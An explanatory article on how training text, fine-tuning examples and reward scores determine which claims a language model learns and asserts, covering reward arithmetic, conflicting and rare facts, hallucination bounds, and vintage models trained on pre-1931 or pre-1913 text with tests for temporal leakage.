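# How Training Data and Reward Shape What a Language Model Treats as True and Useful

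## How do training data and reward shape what a model says?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities from its parameters, not from a table of facts. Training sets the parameters, which number from millions to hundreds of billions.

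Developers shape what a model says mainly by choosing which text it learns from and which of its answers to reward. The model learns which continuations are likely from the text, and which of those to prefer from the reward. Neither signal measures truth directly, so a model can learn to repeat a false claim because many people have written it or because graders approved of it. It says true things to the extent that true statements are more common in the text than false ones, or more likely to be approved by human or automated graders. This is often the case, which is why the models are useful.

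### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model predicts each next token in passages from a huge corpus, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The total penalty over the corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If a phrase continues one way seven times in ten, the best probability to give that continuation is 0.70.

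It is hard to check how closely a model can match its corpus when the corpus is the open web, because nobody knows the true proportions. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, therefore wrote their own corpus of 9 million short puzzle games in which, for instance, a key opens a chest. The key fails one time in five through bad luck, and in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool works. The scripted player changes tools exactly as often as the evidence warrants, which for one kind of obstacle means 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. Small models trained on the games learned this uncertainty along with the moves, changing tools 22% and 56% of the time.

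Real corpora are much bigger and less tidy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of fully open models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The institute used its own pipelines to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text for this stage, so even the "raw" text used to train a current model is partly made by its developers.

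Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction, so the model still learns which text is likely, but developers use a smaller and more carefully selected set of text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this set had about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, worked reasoning and records of software agents carrying out tasks.

The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete. Asked for the capital of Australia, a base model may well reply "Canberra", or it may continue with four more quiz questions, because such text also continues that way.

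Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that answers users. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token, as in pretraining. The model learns the form of an assistant's answer, and it can also learn whatever claims the example answers make.

A demonstration gives the model something to imitate but no grade for its own attempts. Developers get grades by collecting preference data, in which people or another AI model compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. In the usual formulation, only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of 1 means there is a 73% chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer,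 and a gap of 2 means the chance is 88%.

These scores can be unreliable, partly because a reward model approximates preferences that people do not fully share. In early studies compiled by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, annotators agreed with one another 68 to 72% of the time and with researchers 63 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reward model also usually starts as a copy of a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's values.

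When an answer can be checked mechanically, a program can replace the learned judge by running code against tests or comparing the final number with the right one. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that models learn form from demonstrations, taste from preferences, and judgement from checkable rewards.

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the model. In the K2-Horizon version, the model produces between 8 and 128 attempts at the same prompt, and a verifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the group's scores. It then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. If all the attempts in a group earn the same score, there is nothing to compare, and the algorithm discards the group. In this kind of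 reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so it has to produce a correct answer before the algorithm can reinforce it. Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because developers can show the model a correct answer it would never have produced.

The puzzle-playing models show how the reward signal differs from the signal in the corpus. In the puzzles, changing tools is the better choice once the probability that the lock has changed exceeds about 44%. Training on wins and losses lowered the share of tool changes after one failure from 22% to 10% and raised the share after two failures from 56% to 77%. The models played better, but their choices no longer tracked the probability that the lock had changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which the models earned for good choices but not for calibrated probabilities.

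The order of these steps varies. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned its open model Olmo 3 first on demonstrations, then directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning on both checkable and open-ended tasks. The K2 team nearly reversed this order for its largest model. It trained five separate copies with rewards, each in a different subject area, merged them, and then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations. Text prediction takes most of the effort in both cases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent on the 32-billion-parameter model to the base model and about 9 to everything after it.

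### What a model "takes to be true"

A model treats a claim as true, in a behavioural sense, when it asserts the claim in answer to a question, relies on it as a premise while working out something else, or acts on it. For example, a coding agent that calls a function by its old name is acting as if the software library had never changed.

Whether that amounts to belief depends on what belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On both views, behaviour nearly settles whether a system has beliefs. Representationalists also require a certain kind of structure inside the system.

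Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a version of the interpretationist test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in a party game, and forecasting social-science experiments) and asked 16 differently worded questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet. They then tried to predict a model's response to one kind of question from a single number inferred from its responses to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less coherent. This is decent evidence that "takes to be true" refers to something stable in strong models, at least for yes-or-no questions like these.

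What a model says does not always match what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had an open OpenAI model navigate a small maze drawn in text characters. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. Three cases are only an illustration, but they show why testing what a model asserts cannot replace testing what it acts on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a chatbot that only talks contradicts itself, there are no other actions to show which statement is the "true belief". The question of belief can stay open here, since the behaviour can be measured either way.

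### The arithmetic of reward

How far does a given reward move a model away from what the text taught it? There is an exact answer for an idealised case, in which training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short: the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. With the penalty weighted by 1/β, the best possible model, in the form that Christian and colleagues give, is

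new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The base probability is how likely the answer was before reward training. The reward is the answer's score. β (beta) sets how strongly reward counts against the pull of the starting point, and exp is the exponential function, so exp(2) is about 7.39. Z is the sum of base probability × exp(β × reward) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. (Many papers, that of Korbak and colleagues among them, write reward ÷ β instead, so that a large β there means a strong penalty.)

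The formula takes a line or two to derive. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. So the reward minus 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to base probability must be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the expression above. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The mathematics is the same whatever the source of the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers human preferences and automatic checks.

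In a hypothetical example with made-up probabilities, a base model gives only three answers when asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The grader marks each answer right or wrong, and β is 2.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(2 × reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the common misconception) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
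| "No" | 0.29 | 1 | 2.14 | 0.73 |
| "No, though astronauts in low orbit have photographed it" | 0.01 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.92, which is Z. The model is now right 76% of the time, up from 30%.

The misconception keeps a probability of 0.24 despite earning no reward because eliminating it would incur a larger penalty. Leaving the base model unchanged would score 0.30 on the objective. Eliminating the misconception would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.60, for a net score of 0.40. The mixture in the table earns 0.76 and incurs a penalty of 0.22, for a net score of 0.54, and no other mixture scores higher. A β of 5 would reduce the misconception to below 2%.

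Training leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the two correct answers at 29 to 1, whatever the value of β, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. When a grader checks only for correctness, the relative probabilities of correct answers with different emphases and qualifications therefore still come from the training text.

Actual training only approximates this. The K2-Horizon runs used no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that pure reward maximisation, if it runs to its end, makes the model put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. Some of the K2-Horizon runs add a bonus for varied output to guard against this. The formula is best read as a guide to which way, and how hard, reward pushes the model from where it began.

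### Answers too rare to reward

Now suppose the developers reward only the qualified answer. For that answer to reach a probability of one half, 0.01 × exp(β × reward) must equal 0.99, the combined starting probability of the other answers. This requires a β × reward of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. If the answer had started at one in a million, the required value would be about 13.8. In theory, then, an answer ten thousand times rarer needs a β × reward only about three times as large.

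The formula compares finished models but doesn't describe how training produces them. The algorithm can reward only what the model produces. In 128 attempts at one prompt, an answer with probability 0.01 appears at least once 72% of the time, while a one-in-a-million answer appears in about one such batch out of 8,000. Under the formula, the push a rare answer needs grows with the logarithm of its rarity, but the number of attempts needed to produce it grows in proportion to its rarity. Researchers call how often a base model generates the best answers its coverage, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes sufficient coverage from pretraining as a central premise of post-training.

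In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded small open models for producing one film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training did so 99.9% of the time afterward. One that began at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples still never produced it after training. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, reward made a rare action rarer. When the corpus showed the right change of tool in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. The familiar tool usually worked, so training kept strengthening its use instead. But how rare is too rare depends on the number of attempts. With four to eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 action.

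A more finely graded reward can also overcome this difficulty. Clay and colleagues took a competition mathematics problem that a model solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right final answer raised this to 10%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. This is an exception to the rule about rare answers, but a demanding one, because the scheme gave credit for five components of a solution the researchers already had. Changing the training text was simpler. The model that never produced the film quotation did so 43% of the time after fine-tuning on examples that included it, and a right-or-wrong reward then raised this to 100%.

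## When the training text contradicts itself, which claim does the model learn?

Reward training starts from the probabilities a model learned in pretraining, and the pretraining text gives conflicting answers to many questions. Because pretraining only matches the proportions in the text, a model will favour whichever birth year most web pages give for a novelist, whether or not it is correct. If base models tend to favour true claims, the reason must be how true and false claims occur in text. True claims may be more common, false claims may contradict one another as well as the truth, or false claims may tend to appear in text that looks unreliable.

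### Frequency and scattered errors

Frequency strongly affects which claim a model learns when the errors in the training text agree. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, where all the wrong solutions followed a single false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models assigned them about equal probability. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the models assigned the wrong solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions were wrong.

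Errors compete less strongly with the right answer when they differ from each other. Suppose half the documents give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among five different errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. The right answer is then five times as likely as any single error, even though the model has no preference for truth. The model will be right every time if it always outputs its most likely answer, but only half the time if it samples from its probabilities. The right answer would still be the most likely one if only 20% of documents gave it, as long as the other 80% were split evenly among five or more errors.

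This helps users, but it misleads researchers who compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the false answers:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible false answer)

In the example, this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, which correctly shows no preference. A share above 0.5 would mean the model favours the truth more than its frequency explains.

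### Does a text predictor favour truth at equal frequency?

Compression gives one reason to expect a model to learn the correct claim. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. The correct solutions to thousands of problems follow from a few rules, which a model can store once. Random errors follow no rule, so the model has to store each one separately. A model with limited capacity should therefore fit the correct solutions better. By the same argument, correct solutions would have no advantage over false ones that follow an equally simple rule.

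Krestnikov tested this on a corpus of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contained a random mistake. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The table shows the percentage of probability that models of four sizes assigned to the correct solution. A model that matched the frequencies in the corpus would score 50 in every column.

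| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors summed | Random errors, only the error in the corpus | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 |

Most of the large preference for truth that the middle column shows at every model size is an artefact of counting only one of the dozen or so possible errors. A model that hasn't memorised which error the corpus contained spreads its probability over all of them. When they are summed, only the largest model favours the truth, by 9 percentage points. The smaller models' low scores don't show a preference for falsehood, because in a calibration test on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model still put a third of its probability on wrong answers it had never seen. On a second corpus, where each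 problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the largest model scored 59.4, and the advantage for truth appeared from 12 million parameters upward.

The truth had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any size. The scores slightly below 50 are mostly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since shorter strings get more probability. The truth also had no advantage in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", and models trained on equal parts of both versions gave the original a higher probability in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

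If the compression argument is right, the advantage should grow as the false system gets more complicated. The first version of the paper reported that it did. Going from one false rule to two, with each problem's rule drawn at random, raised the model's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47 to 79%. The revised version withdraws this claim because the summed share stayed at 48%. In a second test, which used a single false rule, the largest model's summed share fell slightly, from 56 to 51%, as the number of constants the model had to store rose from 1 to 64. The simplest of these rules is the one exception to the finding about consistent errors, since 56% is above chance. It corrupted only one step of each solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. Compression is now only the motivation for the experiments, and nobody has shown that it causes the 9-point advantage.

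The result does depend on whether the model can predict the error. In larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), the truth's share was 55 to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to between 43 and 45% when Krestnikov let one visible digit of the problem determine which error the corpus used, a pattern the models could learn. The correct answer was still more likely than the particular error the pattern selected, by about 65 to 35 in the 474-million-parameter model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models moved towards the false system or only became less confident in the right answer.

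These results come from small models and artificial errors, so the effect sizes shouldn't be assumed to hold for commercial systems. The contrast between scattered and consistent errors is probably the most useful result. Careless mistakes in arithmetic or dates tend to be scattered, while popular myths and false claims deliberately inserted into the corpus are consistent.

### Cues to a reliable source

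How a claim is written also affects whether a model learns it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on conflicting claims learned faster from formal, correctly spelled text and favoured its claims. The tendency was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already proposed that a model could learn this kind of preference from training itself.

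However, the cue tracks agreement with most of the data, and tracks truth only indirectly. Li and colleagues found that the models favoured whatever features marked text as consistent with the majority, and that changing those features could create new preferences and erase old ones. A minority source's care therefore helps only if text like it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. Polished state media can also benefit from looking like reliable journalism.

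Repetition can also outweigh a source's reliability after training, when a model reads documents supplied with a question. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference.

### How often a fact must appear

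A model can also learn a false claim over a true one because it never learns the true one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, with details such as birth date, university and employer, to measure how many facts a model can store. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

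Those models trained only on useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li next made seven-eighths of the text "junk": biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The junk contradicted nothing, yet with 100 exposures to each useful fact, the amount of useful knowledge stored per parameter fell by as much as a factor of 20. Longer training recovered most of it, and at 1,000 exposures the shortfall was a factor of 1.3. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, even though the model was never told what the token meant.

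Developers have since tried this on real text, with smaller gains. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that models trained with detailed labels, such as the web address, needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark performance of ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping web addresses in news text gave a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose right answer depends on the country. A label of this kind lets a model link each of two conflicting answers to its context instead of averaging them. At least one openly released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each example. The biography experiment would suggest that labels also repair the loss of rare facts at full scale, but none of these results shows that.

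The amount a model learns from a fact-rich source can jump suddenly as the source's share of the corpus grows. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, according to Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into educational web text and varied the biographies' share. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the facts in them when they made up 40%. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

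Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Each unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the prediction penalty most. Spending it on a fact lowers the penalty in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Spending it on general web text lowers the penalty by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because larger models have already learned the most valuable patterns. A fact is worth storing only once its frequency exceeds that competing value, which gives a threshold:

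threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as model size grows. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.28. The experiments gave 1.15, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Tests on the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency and showed the same general pattern.

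This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models recovered with longer training. The difference is probably that their junk text contained almost nothing a model could learn. Web text contains an enormous amount, so it keeps competing for capacity however long training lasts.

Because of this threshold, removing facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. With all 1.28 million biographies included, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none, even when they made up 30% of the mixture. When Gu and colleagues removed half of them, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often, accuracy rose to 37% with little harm to general performance. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared too rarely to reach the threshold, and accuracy was nearly zero. Rewriting facts in a compact form also works, because the same number of tokens then holds more repetitions.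 On real Wikipedia biographies, this raised the number of facts learned 20-fold.

When training text contradicts itself, a false claim can be common enough to pass the threshold for the model to store it, while its correction is too rare to be stored. The counts of true and false statements therefore don't fully explain which claim the model learns.

### Rules compete with single facts

A model that learns a rule can answer questions it has never seen, but the rule takes up capacity. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide the information a model retains about its training data into three parts: reusable rules, single facts that no rule predicts, and a record of which examples were in the training set. If the total is fixed, retaining more of one kind leaves less room for the others.

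The limited information a model has about each fact sets a lower bound on its errors. Suppose true facts are rare among plausible claims, and a model has R nats of information available per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the model accepts every true fact, it must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false claims. With 6.9 nats per fact, that minimum is 0.1%. If learning the rules uses 2 of those nats, the minimum rises to about 0.7%. The bound holds even if the training text contains every fact and no errors.

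Xu and colleagues trained small models on facts about relations and on further facts that follow by rule, as when "Bob is Alice's father" and "Carol is Bob's mother" make Carol Alice's grandmother. They set the threshold for accepting a claim just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted the false claims that were also accepted. Raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led to more false claims being accepted at a given model size, although the number of training examples stayed the same. Adding more rule-based examples didn't reliably help with the single facts. Both changes did less harm in larger models. The theory sets limits but doesn't describe how training divides a model's capacity, so the experiment supports the direction of its predictions more than the exact numbers. Still, the experiment qualifies the hopeful reading of the mathematics experiments, where truth did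 well because it followed rules, since facts such as birthdays don't follow any.

### Facts seen only once

Even with unlimited memory, a model can't store what its corpus doesn't contain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that this forces a certain rate of error, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

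In a random sample of statements about people's birthdays, some people appear many times, some once and some never. According to a statistical estimator due to Alan Turing, the share of statements about people who appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If that share is 20%, about 20% of further statements would concern people missing from the corpus. A model that imitates the source has to produce birthdays for them too, and since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, nearly all of these answers will be false. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, which serve here only to estimate how many it never saw.

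In the form that Kalai and colleagues give, with N training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

share seen once − 2 ÷ (number of wrong alternatives) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

For the birthday example with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines the original version of the bound empirically. It also treats the correction terms as negligible at realistic data sizes, so the error rate depends on the share seen once and on miscalibration.

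The result depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the corpus helps the model guess them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as an example, and contrasts such facts with systematic ones that follow from underlying rules. The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors and states each fact in only one way, though relaxing either assumption should make matters worse. The model must also be calibrated, in the weak sense that the total probability it gives to its likelier answers matches how often such answers occur in the source. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it would scale those probabilities up or down if doing so lowered the penalty.

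Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily break. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. On their account, errors of this kind are inevitable only for base models, and they persist after further training largely because scoring rewards guessing. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and a larger corpus can't prevent it. The database program avoids this because it never says anything new. But Das and Srivastava's proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, where "true" means only that the source could have produced the statement. The proof doesn't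 cover a model that works out a new result from rules it has learned.

The bound is also only a minimum. It does not rule out a model that remembers every fact it saw once, while the models of Gu and colleagues failed on facts they had seen thousands of times. Kalai and Vempala themselves suggested that invented references to books and articles may come from limited capacity, since most published works are mentioned more than once.

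### What mixture optimisers aim at

The proportions of the corpus determine which facts a model learns, so it matters what developers optimise when they set them. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* the method used to choose the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3. They train small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best predicted score. The score is the average loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering, which is lower when the model gives those answers higher probability. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the method did about 12% better than mixing sources in proportion to their size.

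RegMix, a widely used method for choosing training mixtures, minimises the prediction penalty on a reference set of text, according to *CAUSALMIX* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CAUSALMIX* instead selects mixtures of fine-tuning examples by benchmark performance, after 512 trial runs with a small model. It reports that a mixture that favours factual knowledge can weaken complex reasoning, and vice versa.

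These targets include factual accuracy only as part of an average. Olmix rewards a higher probability for the right answer to a quiz question, which partly measures factual knowledge but not how often a model makes false statements when it writes freely. The trial models may also be too small to learn rare facts. Those in Olmix have 30 million parameters, and Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may show no benefit from a fact-rich source that a large model could learn from. Chen and colleagues, however, found that trial models of 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as 1-billion-parameter models, with a correlation above 0.89. That is good evidence that small models can predict average performance across the 52 tasks, but they could still miss the benefit of a source whose facts only the larger model has room to store.

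## What happens when whole classes of sources are left out?

Leaving out a source entirely is the extreme case of choosing a training mixture. Historical text allows a clean experiment because a single date determines which text is left out. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States.

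They also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing the many questions about things nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models scored about the same on core language understanding and numeracy. Leaving out everything written since 1930 therefore greatly reduced talkie's knowledge but had little effect on its command of English or numbers.

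The rest of the gap may have little to do with the date. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page in the corpus is a transcription of a physical source. Older transcription software makes many errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. The two corpora also differ in subject matter, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

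### How a modern judge brings modern habits back

Levine and colleagues couldn't use ready-made example conversations to turn their base model, talkie, into an assistant, because those conversations would have taught it modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant talks. Instead, they built their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie on preferences, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

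After the reward stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. The model learned from its own answers during that stage, so the modern influence came from the judge's scores. A model trained on cookbooks and manuals can already produce a list, and the judge's preferences probably made lists more common. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges.

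Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, avoided a modern judge of this kind. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913. Each answer in its fine-tuning examples may contain only words from a particular passage of period text, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discards any answer that breaks this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself, which gave them 287,860 more examples.

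The restriction seems to reduce performance only slightly. In head-to-head comparisons with GPT-1900, a vintage model fine-tuned on unrestricted answers from a modern model, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time. But TypewriterLM is more than twice as large as GPT-1900, which may hide some of the loss in performance.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a looser standard. A small OpenAI model screened modern fine-tuning examples and kept only "timeless" ones, which mention no real people, events or dates. Most examples passed because they concern formatting, mathematics or code. Luo and colleagues argue that screening out explicit facts isn't enough, since modern wording and shades of meaning remain. The right standard probably depends on the use. A test of economic forecasting needs a model without information about later events, while a study of attitudes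 in 1913 needs a model without later attitudes as well.

### How builders test for leaks

Temporal leakage occurs when text from after the cut-off gets into the corpus. A library catalogue may give the wrong year, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

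Researchers can look for leaks by measuring a text's surprisal, the same penalty that pretraining lowers. Descriptions of events missing from a model's training data should have higher surprisal. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured the surprisal of each description. Average surprisal for the vintage models began to rise around the cut-off and stayed higher afterward, while for a modern Llama model it stayed roughly flat.

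An average like this can hide individual leaks, so they also asked the models what each event was and when it happened. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The higher figure in each range counts answers that give some correct information beyond the question, and the lower figure counts only those that also give the correct year.

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
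|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3 | 0.0–0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5 | 0.0–0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5 | 0.0 |

The recall test found no leaks in TimeCapsuleLLM, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the model recalls almost nothing from its own period either. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own model's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials that the catalogue had dated by the year each series began.

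Ranke-4B, a family of models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, has several cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, so a researcher can compare two models that differ mainly in the added years. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, made such a comparison for classical Chinese, where dating the text is much harder because the open collections carry no publication dates. Liu's first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty.

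For the second attempt, Liu had a language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and then deleted paragraphs that contained later names and dates. Searching for the same names and dates afterwards found almost nothing, but that showed only that the deletion rules had run. A search for markers the rules hadn't used found at least four books that may date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

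To test the trained model, Liu used court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, which describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Some years are harder to predict for every model, so Liu divided the vintage model's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same text:

relative surprisal = bits per character for the vintage model ÷ bits per character for the modern model

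The result was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, which is 1.38 times as high. When Liu replaced the vintage model with other modern models, this ratio was close to 1.

Liu then trained two smaller models on corpora that were identical except that one had 2.7% more text, taken from later court records and books. The added text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models diverged only for events from the 1820s onward, where the added records begin. This is good evidence that the test responds to missing sources. It also puts the real boundary nearer 1820 than 1840, because the court chronicle for the reign that began in 1821 was compiled in 1856. But none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the later material found by searching the corpus, because a few stray pages barely change an average over thousands of paragraphs.

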